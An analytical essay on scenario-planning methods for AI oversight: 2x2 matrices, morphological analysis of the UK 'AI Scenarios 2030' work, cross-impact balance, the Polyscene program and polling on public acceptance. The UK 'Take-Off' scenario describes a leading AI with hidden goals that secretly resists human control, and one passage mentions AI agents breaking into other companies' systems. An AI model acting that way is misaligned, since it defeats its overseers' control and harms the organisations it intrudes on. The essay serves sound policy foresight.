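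| Janssen's scenario | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy regulation, high acceptance | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Light regulation, low acceptance | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Heavy regulation, low acceptance | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Light regulation, high acceptance | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and some combinations of *p*, *q* and the correlation are impossible. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, the correlation can't exceed 0.5, because the two outcomes can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs.

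Acceptance and regulation influence each other in Janssen's scenarios, but the direction of the effect varies. Two scenarios fit a positive correlation. In the "human-centered" future, enthusiasm for AI leads to more rules, which build trust and raise acceptance further. In the "indifference" future, the government leaves AI alone because few people want it. The other two scenarios fit a negative correlation. In the "uninhibited" future, the government holds back on regulation because people are enthusiastic about AI, and in the remaining one, fear of AI leads to strict rules.

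Each scenario is believable alone, but the four make conflicting assumptions about how governments respond to public opinion. That response is a third driver, arguably more interesting than either axis. The last two rows of the table are most relevant to a planner who thinks governments tighten rules when people are afraid and relax them when people are enthusiastic, and the first two rows to a planner who expects the opposite.

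The feedback also makes some scenarios unstable. Janssen expects most people in the "uninhibited" future to demand stricter rules as the harm to their rights and privacy becomes clear. For the "indifference" future, she cites a finding that 77% of people worldwide already agree that AI needs heavy regulation, and she assumes that share would rise as acceptance fell. If governments gave in, both futures would become heavily regulated, so they may be better understood as temporary stages than as conditions that could last for decades.

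Wright and Cairns's check would probably miss a problem of this size. It works only if someone finds a corner implausible, and a future with a 10% chance is plausible, especially once a good writer has explained how it comes about. A more sensitive check is to ask the team whether learning the outcome of one driver would change its estimate of the other. With the figures above, someone who learned that regulation would be heavy should raise the probability of high acceptance from 50% to 80%. If the estimate changes that much, the team can merge the two drivers and choose another. Janssen could not easily have chosen another driver, because she had no ranked list.

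When the two axes are correlated, some of the four scenarios are less likely than others, but those can still be worth preparing for. A regulator might reasonably spend more time on a 10% future in which the public turns against it than on a 40% future in which everything goes well, but it should know that the first is less likely.

### A grid or a frame for discussion

Even two independent axes leave out a great deal. Roth and colleagues point out that in Wright and Cairns's procedure, a third factor can replace one of the first two but can't be added to them. UNDP's advice to reintroduce other drivers in the narratives helps only partly, since the writer then has to choose one outcome of each driver for every scenario. In Janssen's futures, job losses and the dominance of large technology companies appear mostly as results of the two axes, although either could change for other reasons.

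The two ends of an axis can also leave out possibilities. Roth and colleagues examined a published matrix on digital transformation in which one axis ran from laissez-faire to proactive public policy and the other from business process management to collaborative management. They argued that neither pair covers every option or rules out overlap between its ends. Treating each of the four ends as a separate yes-or-no question gave them 16 combinations instead of four. "Heavy" and "light" regulation have the same weakness. A country could regulate AI strictly in hospitals and hardly at all in entertainment, or pass demanding laws and never fund inspectors to enforce them.

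Roth and colleagues' remedy is less convincing than their criticism. Sixteen scenarios are too many for most groups to discuss without a way to screen them, and regulation is often a matter of degree, so yes-or-no categories lose middle cases too.

Those middle cases are relevant to people planning for ordinary outcomes. According to an OECD (2024) meeting summary, one member of the expert group asked for "mediocre futures", in which a few AI capabilities advance dramatically while much else stays the same. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) includes more intermediate outcomes by placing four scenarios along a single line, with AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. However, the scenarios are built on only one driver, so public acceptance and the strength of regulators could vary widely within each.

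Defenders of the matrix reply that it is a frame for discussion and that critics expect too much of it. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* describes the technique as quick, flexible and useful for checking whether a policy works under a range of conditions. On this view, the four futures don't have to be complete or equally likely, as long as they get people who had one future in mind to take three others seriously. A simple grid that everyone can remember may do that better than a thorough analysis.

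Research on how practitioners use the matrix supports only part of this defence. Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt followed professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research for two years (*Practicing the scenario axes technique*, 2006). The axes were supposed to align different views of the future, but the researchers found that they did not. The futurists interpreted the axes in three ways, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation". Someone who sees the axes as scaffolding will be happy to discard them once the scenarios are coherent, while a colleague who sees them as a backbone will object when a scenario departs from its quadrant. The two can agree on which axes to use without noticing that they disagree about their purpose. The study covered one institute and did not concern AI, but AI oversight has no obvious feature that would prevent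 the same confusion.

Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found a similar split among planners of the same school, some of whom treated the matrix as a grid and others as a set of frames. They see advantages and drawbacks in both approaches and want planners to choose between them deliberately. They also think the method is harder to use well than it looks.

Correlation between the two drivers does the most harm when people read the matrix as a grid, because each corner then stands for a combination of outcomes and readers will treat the four as comparable. It matters less if the corners are frames, or ways of looking at a problem, since an unlikely frame can still expose a weak assumption. The OECD's matrix is easier to defend as a set of frames because the participants had a day and a half to question it together, which people who only read published scenarios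 can't do.

Frames also influence what people discuss. Delegates given a grid about safety and access will probably spend less time on who should pay for inspections or whether citizens would tolerate them. The defence therefore justifies using imperfect axes but not arbitrary ones, and organisers who rely on it should publish the drivers they rejected so that readers can try a different pair.

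## Combining more than two drivers consistently

Using more than two drivers lets a team vary public acceptance, regulation, AI progress and international relations separately, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of *n* drivers has *m* possible outcomes, there are *m*ⁿ combinations, so five drivers with two outcomes each give 32, and six drivers with five outcomes each give 15,625. Nobody could write or read that many scenarios, and some of the combinations contradict themselves. The team has to discard nearly all of them, and how it does so affects which futures policymakers get to consider.

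### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, the team lists all the combinations of outcomes and removes the inconsistent ones. It checks outcomes in pairs instead of examining every combination. If it decides that two outcomes can't occur together, it removes every combination that contains both. With five two-outcome drivers, each such decision rules out 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three drivers can still turn out in eight ways. The method saves more work in larger studies. Six drivers with five outcomes each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of outcomes to check.

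The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how British officials used this method for a set of AI scenarios that they built in 2023 and published in April 2025. They chose five drivers: AI capability, access to AI, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, they defined an axis between two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They tested each outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations they found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to choose the final five. More than 70 experts contributed to the exercise as a whole.

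Excluding four pairs can be enough to reduce 32 combinations to 13, so the office may have removed more than half of the possible futures with a few judgements. Its 2026 report doesn't list the 19 rejected combinations, so readers can't check whether they would have rejected the same ones.

Checking outcomes in pairs also misses contradictions among three outcomes. Strict regulation can coexist with low public support if the government doesn't depend on voters. A government that does depend on voters can regulate strictly if support is high, or regulate lightly if support is low. Each pair is therefore possible, but strict regulation, low support and a government that depends on voters would be hard to sustain together for a decade. Someone has to look for such contradictions in the combinations that pass the pairwise check.

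### What a vote for diversity selects

The experts voted for the five scenarios they judged "most diverse and informative". Diversity is a property of a set, so nobody can judge it by looking at one scenario at a time. The Government Office for Science's description suggests that the experts voted for individual favourites and didn't compare the 1,287 possible sets of five from the 13 scenarios. If so, the five most popular scenarios could easily resemble each other. This may have happened to some extent, because the office later merged two of the original five on the grounds that they overlapped.

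How informative a scenario is depends on who reads it. An employment minister would learn most from a future with mass unemployment, and a cyber security agency from one with constant attacks. Experts will probably also find a scenario more informative if it is dramatic or new to them, so I expect a vote of this kind to favour striking futures over ordinary ones. The vote does not show how likely a scenario is, and the office left likelihood outside the scope of its scenarios.

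Voting has an advantage over an automatic rule, because experts can reject a scenario that passes every check on pairs but makes no sense as a story. A team could keep that advantage by having a computer find the most varied sets of five scenarios and asking the experts to choose among them.

### The five UK scenarios

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published an updated set with six drivers, having separated the effect on jobs from adoption. The office now scores each driver from 1 to 5. The ends of each scale mark what it considers plausible for 2030, so a score of 1 for capability still means AI is substantially more capable than in 2026, and at 5 for security some people still misuse it. A high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best systems. A high score for job displacement means AI mainly replaces workers.

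| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation | Situation in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress has slowed and organisations give AI little autonomy |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Freely available models spread both economic benefits and attacks |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI mostly assists workers, and allies share safety standards |
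| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Two US companies dominate and AI replaces many office workers |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts and secretly resists human control |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both assume slow technical progress. In Slow Burn, AI companies suffer a market correction in 2028, public opposition deters some organisations from using AI, and cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, businesses switch to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Criminals and hostile states use AI to run attack campaigns that last for weeks, and Western regulators have little influence over the leading Chinese systems.

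In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI is more advanced and can automate most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have led to better safety research and to shared standards among allies, although the allies struggle to confirm that other countries comply. Unemployment remains stable because people stay involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, firms hand whole projects to AI, only half of the people it replaces find new work, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

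Take-Off is the only scenario with the fastest progress. In it, AI automates AI research and improves rapidly. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and its operators dismiss warnings because they are in an arms race.

The office left out UK government action so that departments could add their own policies. This avoids a weakness of Janssen's matrix, where one axis already fixed the level of regulation. Public trust appears as one part of adoption.

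Adding up the differences between two scenarios' scores gives a rough measure of how far apart they are, with a maximum of 24. Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 points apart. The most similar pair, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are 8 points apart, so the set is reasonably varied by this measure.

But it leaves out two kinds of future that matter for oversight. No scenario combines advanced AI with low adoption, because the office generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more. The office acknowledges that legal, regulatory or cultural barriers could prevent this. A country that had powerful AI but chose to restrict it would fit the missing combination. The set also has no scenario that combines the fastest progress with good security or international cooperation. A reader who compares the five could conclude that very advanced AI leads to a loss of control, though only one scenario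 includes such AI.

The office does not describe any new screening of the 15,625 combinations that six five-point scales allow. Four of the five scenarios update earlier ones, so they still depend partly on the judgements and votes of 2023.

The Transformation Economy scenario shows why a yes-or-no test of pairs can be too crude. It combines high security with very low international cooperation. In an annex on how the drivers affect each other, the office argues that no country can guarantee security alone, which counts against this pair. It also argues that closed models have more safeguards, and in this scenario two companies with closed models control nearly the whole market. Those safeguards might outweigh the lack of cooperation, but morphological analysis cannot weigh the two effects because the team must either allow the pair or strike it out.

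### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance replaces the yes-or-no test with scores that can be added. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the procedure. Experts judge how strongly each outcome of a driver directly promotes or restricts each outcome of every other driver, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a combination of outcomes, an analyst adds up the scores they give to each possible outcome of each driver. The combination is consistent if, for every driver, no other outcome has a higher total than the one in the combination.

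In symbols, let *zᵢ* be the outcome of driver *i* in the combination *z*, and let *C*(*zᵢ* → *l*) be the score that this outcome gives to outcome *l* of driver *j*. The total for outcome *l* is

*θⱼ*(*l*) = Σᵢ *C*(*zᵢ* → *l*)

where the sum runs over all the other drivers. The combination is consistent if

*θⱼ*(*zⱼ*) ≥ *θⱼ*(*l*)

for every driver *j* and every outcome *l* of that driver. The rule allows ties, and Weimer-Jehle calls a combination with a tie "marginally" consistent if nothing in it fares worse. He recommends scores that sum to zero across the rival outcomes of a driver, so that whatever promotes one outcome restricts the others.

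Critics of earlier cross-impact methods, which date from 1968, argued that experts' judgements are too rough for complex calculations. The calculation here uses only addition and comparison, so anyone can check it by hand.

It can still reveal connections that the experts never stated. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five acquaintances who may each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Some of them influence each other, and one reliably takes the opposite view to another. Only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinion are consistent. Either everyone is indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree and Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, but neither directly influences the other, so a check on pairs would not have ruled out a disagreement between them.

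### A worked example

An invented example has three drivers: public support for AI oversight (high or low), the overseer (a public body or the developers) and serious incidents (rare or frequent). In the table, a positive score favours high support, a public body or rare incidents. Each driver's other outcome gets the same score with the opposite sign.

| Outcome | Effect on support | Effect on overseer | Effect on incidents |
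|---|---|---|---|
| High support | – | +2 | 0 |
| Low support | – | −2 | 0 |
| Public body | +2 | – | +2 |
| Developers | −1 | – | −2 |
| Rare incidents | −1 | −1 | – |
| Frequent incidents | +2 | +1 | – |

The scores represent a simple theory. People are more willing to support oversight when a public body runs it and when they can see AI's harm. A public body prevents more incidents than developers do when they oversee themselves. When incidents are rare, people see less need for oversight.

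For each of the eight combinations, the next table gives the total effect on every driver and lists any outcomes that have a better-supported alternative.

| Combination | Support | Overseer | Incidents | Outcomes that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, public body, rare | +1 | +1 | +2 | None |
| High, public body, frequent | +4 | +3 | +2 | Frequent |
| High, developers, rare | −2 | +1 | −2 | All three |
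| High, developers, frequent | +1 | +3 | −2 | Developers |
| Low, public body, rare | +1 | −3 | +2 | Low, public body |
| Low, public body, frequent | +4 | −1 | +2 | All three |
| Low, developers, rare | −2 | −3 | −2 | Rare |
| Low, developers, frequent | +1 | −1 | −2 | Low |

The only consistent combination is high support, a public body in charge and rare incidents. The worst future combines low support, developers in charge and frequent incidents, and only its support level is inconsistent. Putting developers in charge lowers support by 1, but frequent incidents raise it by 2, so support should be high.

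An analyst can also trace how an inconsistent combination changes by repeatedly replacing every failing outcome with its better-supported alternative. Starting from the worst future, public support rises first, then a public body takes over, and then incidents become rare, much as reform might follow a series of accidents.

Now suppose the experts decide that frequent incidents have no effect on support, perhaps because repeated failures would make some people demand oversight and convince others that it doesn't work. The +2 becomes 0. The total effect on support in the worst future is now −1, so low support is the outcome that fits the scores, and the combination is consistent. The good future stays consistent too, because incidents in it are rare.

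So one expert judgement decides whether the set includes the bad future. A policymaker who saw only the single future produced by the original score might conclude that poor oversight corrects itself. The new score adds a future in which poor oversight persists. Even reducing the score from +2 to +1 would have added it, because that produces a tie, and few experts could say with confidence whether this effect deserves a 1 or a 2.

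### Testing the scores

It makes sense to vary the scores and check which scenarios remain consistent. In their study of German energy policy, Ross and Ross had the simulated experts give each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. They then drew new scores around the original ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest. They also added separate random changes to the whole table and measured how often a scenario remained consistent.

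The same treatment would have revealed the problem in the worked example. Suppose the experts had the lowest confidence in the +2, its errors followed a normal curve, and all the other scores stayed fixed. About a quarter of the draws would be +1 or less, and the bad future would appear in all of those. If the experts had the highest confidence in the +2, the bad future would almost never appear. Teams that publish only the scenarios from their original table leave readers to assume that every score was equally reliable.

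That quarter shows how sensitive the set is to doubt about one score, not the probability of the bad future. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining consistency by the rule for comparing totals, not by the probability of different combinations. It describes the method, when used honestly, as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold".

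For a model of interacting global crises, the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* allows scores to come from literature reviews, expert consultations and the estimates of experienced analysts. The number of scores needed grows quickly. The six drivers in the UK scenarios, each with five points, would need 750 scores. This is twice the number of pairs in a morphological analysis, because the effect of capability on security can differ from the effect of security on capability.

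Simple addition also has drawbacks. Two weak effects can cancel a strong one, and no effect can depend on a combination of circumstances unless the team adds a special rule. Ross and Ross included such a rule, under which fast permits helped the electricity grid more when public acceptance was high. They also warn that a consistent combination can still make an incoherent story. The method tests whether the outcomes fit the scores, and the scores may rest on conflicting assumptions.

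A more serious objection for AI oversight is that the method favours stable futures. In the worked example, it rejects the combination of high support, developers in charge and frequent incidents. Yet late 2026 looked rather like that, since voters favoured stricter guardrails, developers still did much of the monitoring, and AI agents had recently broken into other companies' systems. This situation might well last until 2030, the date of the UK scenarios. A team that looks only a few years ahead should therefore examine the combinations that the method only narrowly rejects, since some could be long transitions.

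Following the changes step by step recovers some of these transitions, but the path depends on the rule used to update the outcomes. If all the failing outcomes in the example change at once, three of the eight starting points end up alternating between two combinations. If only one outcome changes at a time, in the order support, overseer, incidents, all eight lead to the good future. Weimer-Jehle notes that the updating rule never alters which combinations are consistent. However, the path may matter more to someone designing an institution.

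### Generating sequences of events

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program, also called Polyscene, that starts from the present and searches for sequences of events. The program is adapted from automated planning, a branch of AI that looks for a series of actions leading to a goal, but it replaces the goal with a limit on the number of events. It returns one scenario for each combination of driver outcomes it can reach within that limit.

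An analyst must first list the actors, their aims, the events that can occur, and each event's preconditions and effects. The analyst also specifies the drivers, the organisation's concerns and the future it expects. The program rejects a sequence if an actor does something that neither serves its aims nor responds to another actor's action, or if an event has no connection to the rest of the story. It also rejects sequences that break a stated rule, leave every concern unchanged or end in the expected future.

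Abdelwahed and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified version of the oil crisis that Shell explored. The drivers are whether the oil producers stay united and whether war breaks out. With a limit of three events, the program finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, an oil-importing country sends supplies to its ally and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers split and the importer's economy grows. The program misses a future with both a split and a war because that would need four events.

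They then ran the program on real conflicts, using news data and other records to describe relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021. The model included 65 types of event and allowed up to five events per scenario. The six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 possible combinations. The program could reach eight of these combinations, and finding them took 8.4 seconds on a laptop.

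Five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of them fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs (Iran and Ukraine, Russia and the United States) did not, and neither did any of the ten pairs that were at peace in all eight scenarios.

Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, but that is an easy standard to beat because anyone who followed the news in 2020 would have ranked the same three pairs highly. The starting data already showed Iran as hostile to both Israel and the United States. When Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the countries and wrote the rules, they also knew which wars had broken out. They set their thresholds using news from before 2021, which limits the benefit of hindsight but can't remove it. They present the result as an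 illustration, not a standalone test. A comparison with scenarios that experts wrote in 2020 would be more informative.

The program was also better at identifying outcomes than the events leading to them. In its scenario for the Russian invasion, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support against Russia, although the starting data listed Iran as hostile to Ukraine. Many sequences of events can lead to the same outcome, and the program keeps the first one it finds. Someone who wants to know how a crisis might develop, and where to intervene, needs the more likely sequences.

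The program's misses have three causes. One is that some futures required more events than its limit allowed. The war in Ukraine overlapped with both of Iran's wars, but none of the eight scenarios includes such an overlap. When Abdelwahed and colleagues raised the limit to seven events, the program found 11 outcomes, including one in which Russia was at war with Ukraine while Iran was at war with the United States.

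A second test, on shipping routes, exposed a problem with how the model represented events. The program found a future in which ships avoided the Suez Canal, as they did after the Red Sea attacks that began in late 2023, but it missed the factory closures that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production in Europe. In the model, a factory closed only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals that used up its stock of parts. A delay counted as one late delivery however long it lasted, so one very long delay couldn't close a factory. Even with a limit of seven events, the program found no closures.

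Other possibilities were missing from the model. During a drought at the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail from January 2024. The program found a future in which ships avoided the canal, but they did so because of a blockage and went around South America, since nobody had included the railway.

For AI oversight, the equivalent of the missing railway might be a kind of institution that nobody has thought of yet. The list of events would also be harder to compile than it was for the conflict model, which used an established classification of what states do to each other. Abdelwahed and colleagues had to assemble the shipping events from five sources and decide what each one required and changed, and an analyst of AI oversight would probably have to do similar work.

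The limit on events could bias such a model too. A public backlash might take two events, an accident and a protest, while a working inspectorate might take seven or eight, including an inquiry, a bill, a vote, a budget, the hiring of inspectors and the first inspections. If every event counts equally toward the limit, a model with a low limit will produce many crises and few functioning institutions, regardless of which is more likely. An analyst could reduce this bias by treating the creation of an agency as a single event, but the model would then omit the stages at which opponents might block the agency.

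## Public acceptance as a driver of the scenarios

People may oppose an oversight agency because they like AI and resent the agency delaying it, or because they distrust the government that runs the agency. Scenario writers often combine such attitudes in one driver called "acceptance". In one of Janssen's low-acceptance futures, for example, citizens distrust both AI and the government, so a reader can't tell which attitude makes oversight difficult. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest separating at least three attitudes: what people think of AI, how much oversight they want, and how much they trust a particular overseer.

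### Attitudes that move separately

People who fear AI tend to want more oversight. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much. Among those who expected AI's effects to be very negative, 83% said it had done too little.

Negative views of AI are only loosely linked to demand for regulation. According to Gallup (2026), negative views are especially pronounced among younger adults, and 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good. Yet younger voters seem less insistent on regulation. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 69% of those under 30 called federal regulation of AI urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. The age pattern isn't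 settled, because poll results differ on whether younger or older people are more worried about the pace of AI.

Americans' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends heavily on party. Democrats want more oversight than Republicans do but now have less confidence in the government to provide it. 77% of Democrats told Annenberg that the government had done too little, against 53% of Republicans. In 2024, 54% of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, against 70% of Republicans. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, Democrats had become the more doubtful party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

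This reversal is not visible in the national total. In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a view that Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) describes as largely consistent since 2023. Scenarios set in 2030 span the 2028 presidential election. A regulator that answers to the president could keep the same overall approval through that election even if many of its supporters and opponents switch sides.

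### What a single axis hides

Crossing just two of these attitudes gives four kinds of public. The reactions below are reasonable guesses, not survey findings.

| View of AI | View of the overseer | Likely reaction to a new AI inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Trusting | Accepts it if useful products still arrive |
| Favourable | Distrustful | Sees it as obstruction and prefers self-regulation |
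| Distrustful | Trusting | Wants it to have stronger powers |
| Distrustful | Distrustful | Wants a different overseer, or a ban |

An axis for acceptance of AI merges the first two rows into "high" and the last two into "low". This leaves out whether people trust the inspectorate, which is what an institutional designer most needs to know. If people distrust AI but trust the inspectorate, the government can give the inspectorate more staff and authority. If they distrust both, extra powers may increase the opposition, and the government would do better to make the inspectorate more independent.

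Most research on acceptance can't fill this gap, because it concerns AI itself rather than its oversight. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and classed only 17 under AI ethics and governance. It found that researchers often use "acceptance", "attitude" and "trust" interchangeably, and that people tend to support AI that assists professionals, as in medical diagnosis, but doubt AI that replaces human judgement or threatens rights, as in surveillance. An overseer that used AI to scan people's chats could therefore meet resistance from people who welcome AI in hospitals.

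Even acceptance of AI itself has different sources in different places. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples of the World Values Survey, which asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who chose one of those answers, 57% said good. The best predictor of that answer was a belief that science and technology make the world better. The paper also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, leaving out their views on AI. The favourable share ranged from 49% to 62% across the groups, but group membership explained less than 1% of the variation between individuals, so a scenario in which "traditionalists" reject AI and "liberals" embrace it would greatly exaggerate the differences between these groups.

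Trust in institutions was associated with a favourable view of AI in some groups but not in others. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it, or because they distrust those institutions and hope that AI will do better. The survey can't distinguish between these reasons, but the second possibility is a reason for scenario writers not to assume that falling trust in government always lowers acceptance of AI.

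The results also generalize poorly across countries. Flanders and Nungsari measured how often their model gave a randomly chosen favourable respondent a higher score than an unfavourable one, where guessing would succeed half the time. The model succeeded about 77% of the time when its training data included every country. When they tested it on a country left out of the training data, the average fell to 65%, and in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it did little better than chance. A team writing global scenarios should therefore not assume that other publics will react as Americans do. The survey question also doesn't measure support for regulation, and interviewing began in 2024 and 2025, before the AI break-ins of summer 2026.

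### Who should oversee AI

In polls, Americans widely agree that the government should act on AI, but they agree much less on who should oversee it, partly because pollsters offer different choices. In October 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In December 2025, Fox News pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to pick an overseer (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), whereas the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked adults who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI.

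| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Who should determine development? | International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations lead; AI companies come fourth |
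| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Should federal or state government take the lead? | Federal 52% |

The tech industry comes first in both Fox News polls and fourth in the Future of Life Institute's. In the December poll, voters who wanted an independent scientific body had to choose between politicians and companies. In the May poll, "responsibility" could mean the power to oversee AI or a duty to behave well, so someone who wanted companies punished for accidents might give the same answer as someone who favoured self-regulation. These results are therefore weak evidence that Americans want the industry to regulate itself. In an earlier poll of 1,001 people, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI.

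Support for international oversight also seems to depend on how the pollster describes it. International scientific organisations did well in the Future of Life Institute's survey, but voters in the May poll split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. Respondents may picture quite different institutions when they read "scientists" and "other countries", though an international inspectorate would need both.

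Independent AI oversight is also popular outside the United States. In 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024, majorities favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). These respondents supported the authority in principle, before it had a budget, a director or a record of mistakes.

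### What people say they would give up

Several pollsters have asked whether people would support AI regulation if it had a drawback, usually slower progress. In a Gallup poll, 80% of US adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority chose stricter regulation even when warned that the country might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

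Many Americans may not mind much if strict rules end their country's lead in AI. In June 2026, 43% of US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), however, very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and people generally wanted companies and the government to share the job of managing it.

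All these questions place the burden on the country or the AI industry, so respondents did not have to weigh a personal loss of privacy, money or time. Answers can change considerably when respondents are told who gains and who loses. In the 11-country survey, support for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. A survey for scenario work should describe one oversight arrangement, state what respondents would personally lose under it, and ask whether they would still support it. Repeating the question with a different overseer would separate distrust of the institution from unwillingness to accept those losses.

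### How scenario writers have treated the public

In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science made public sentiment one of five parts of its adoption driver. The others are use by consumers, use by businesses, the autonomy that people give to AI, and effects on society. A single score from 1 to 5 covers them all, so it can't also show how the public feels:

| Scenario | Adoption score | Public mood in 2030 |
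|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Considerable opposition, with populist parties campaigning against AI |
| Open Frontier | 3 | Mixed |
| Augmented Growth | 4 | Fairly high trust in AI after public services improve |
| Take-Off | 4 | Strong hostility in parts of the population, with mass protests |
| Transformation Economy | 5 | Large protests, with AI the decisive political issue |

Organised opposition appears in scenarios with adoption scores of 1, 4 and 5, and the two scenarios that score 4 have very different public moods. This is realistic, since employers can adopt AI whether or not the public likes it, but readers who assume that high adoption means high acceptance would misunderstand most of the scenarios.

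In its list of limitations, the office acknowledges that societal trust could be one of the most important factors in AI adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention. But the scenarios leave such intervention out, so in Transformation Economy AI decides elections and the government has not yet responded. A department that wants to test an inspectorate in that scenario has to decide for itself whether the protesters would welcome it or consider it too weak.

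Public opposition could also affect other drivers. In early 2026, 49% of 1,330 US adults opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). If opponents stopped enough construction, they would limit computing power, which the UK office counts under capability.

Making public mood a seventh driver with five points would multiply the possible combinations by five, to 78,125. A simpler solution is to use each of the five scenarios twice, once with a public that trusts the proposed overseer and once with a public that doesn't. That gives ten cases, which a policy team could work through in a day or two.

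The CEPS experts mostly gave the public a weak role. They gave it slightly more influence where markets direct research, presumably because companies need customers, but according to Aires Gomes and colleagues, the experts expected nudging of users' preferences to erode that influence. The group could draw on knowledge of public opinion through a participant from the polling company Ipsos, but nobody attended simply as a citizen.

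### What happened when the public saw the UK scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science consulted the public about its first set of scenarios. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) reports that the research company Thinks recruited 32 people with a mix of backgrounds and opinions on AI in three locations. Each person attended two workshops.

In the first workshop, held face to face, facilitators explored what participants already knew, then asked them to rank four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints. The office had added laws and regulations to "constraints" because its original drivers would have left participants no way to discuss them. Participants then read summaries of the five scenarios, discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each, and returned to their rankings. In the second workshop, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first and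 discussed who should do what about the main risks.

| Scenario | Main attraction | Main fear | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Faster advances, especially in medicine | Accidents and misuse, including terrorism | Largely plausible; some felt it had already begun |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Easier tasks and possible economic growth | Job losses and inequality | Inevitable, including the public backlash |
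| AI "Wild West" | Help with chores and health monitoring | Fraud on a scale that authorities can't police | Somewhat plausible if government regulates badly |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Advanced assistants and safer driverless cars | Loss of human autonomy, cyber-attacks | Mixed views |
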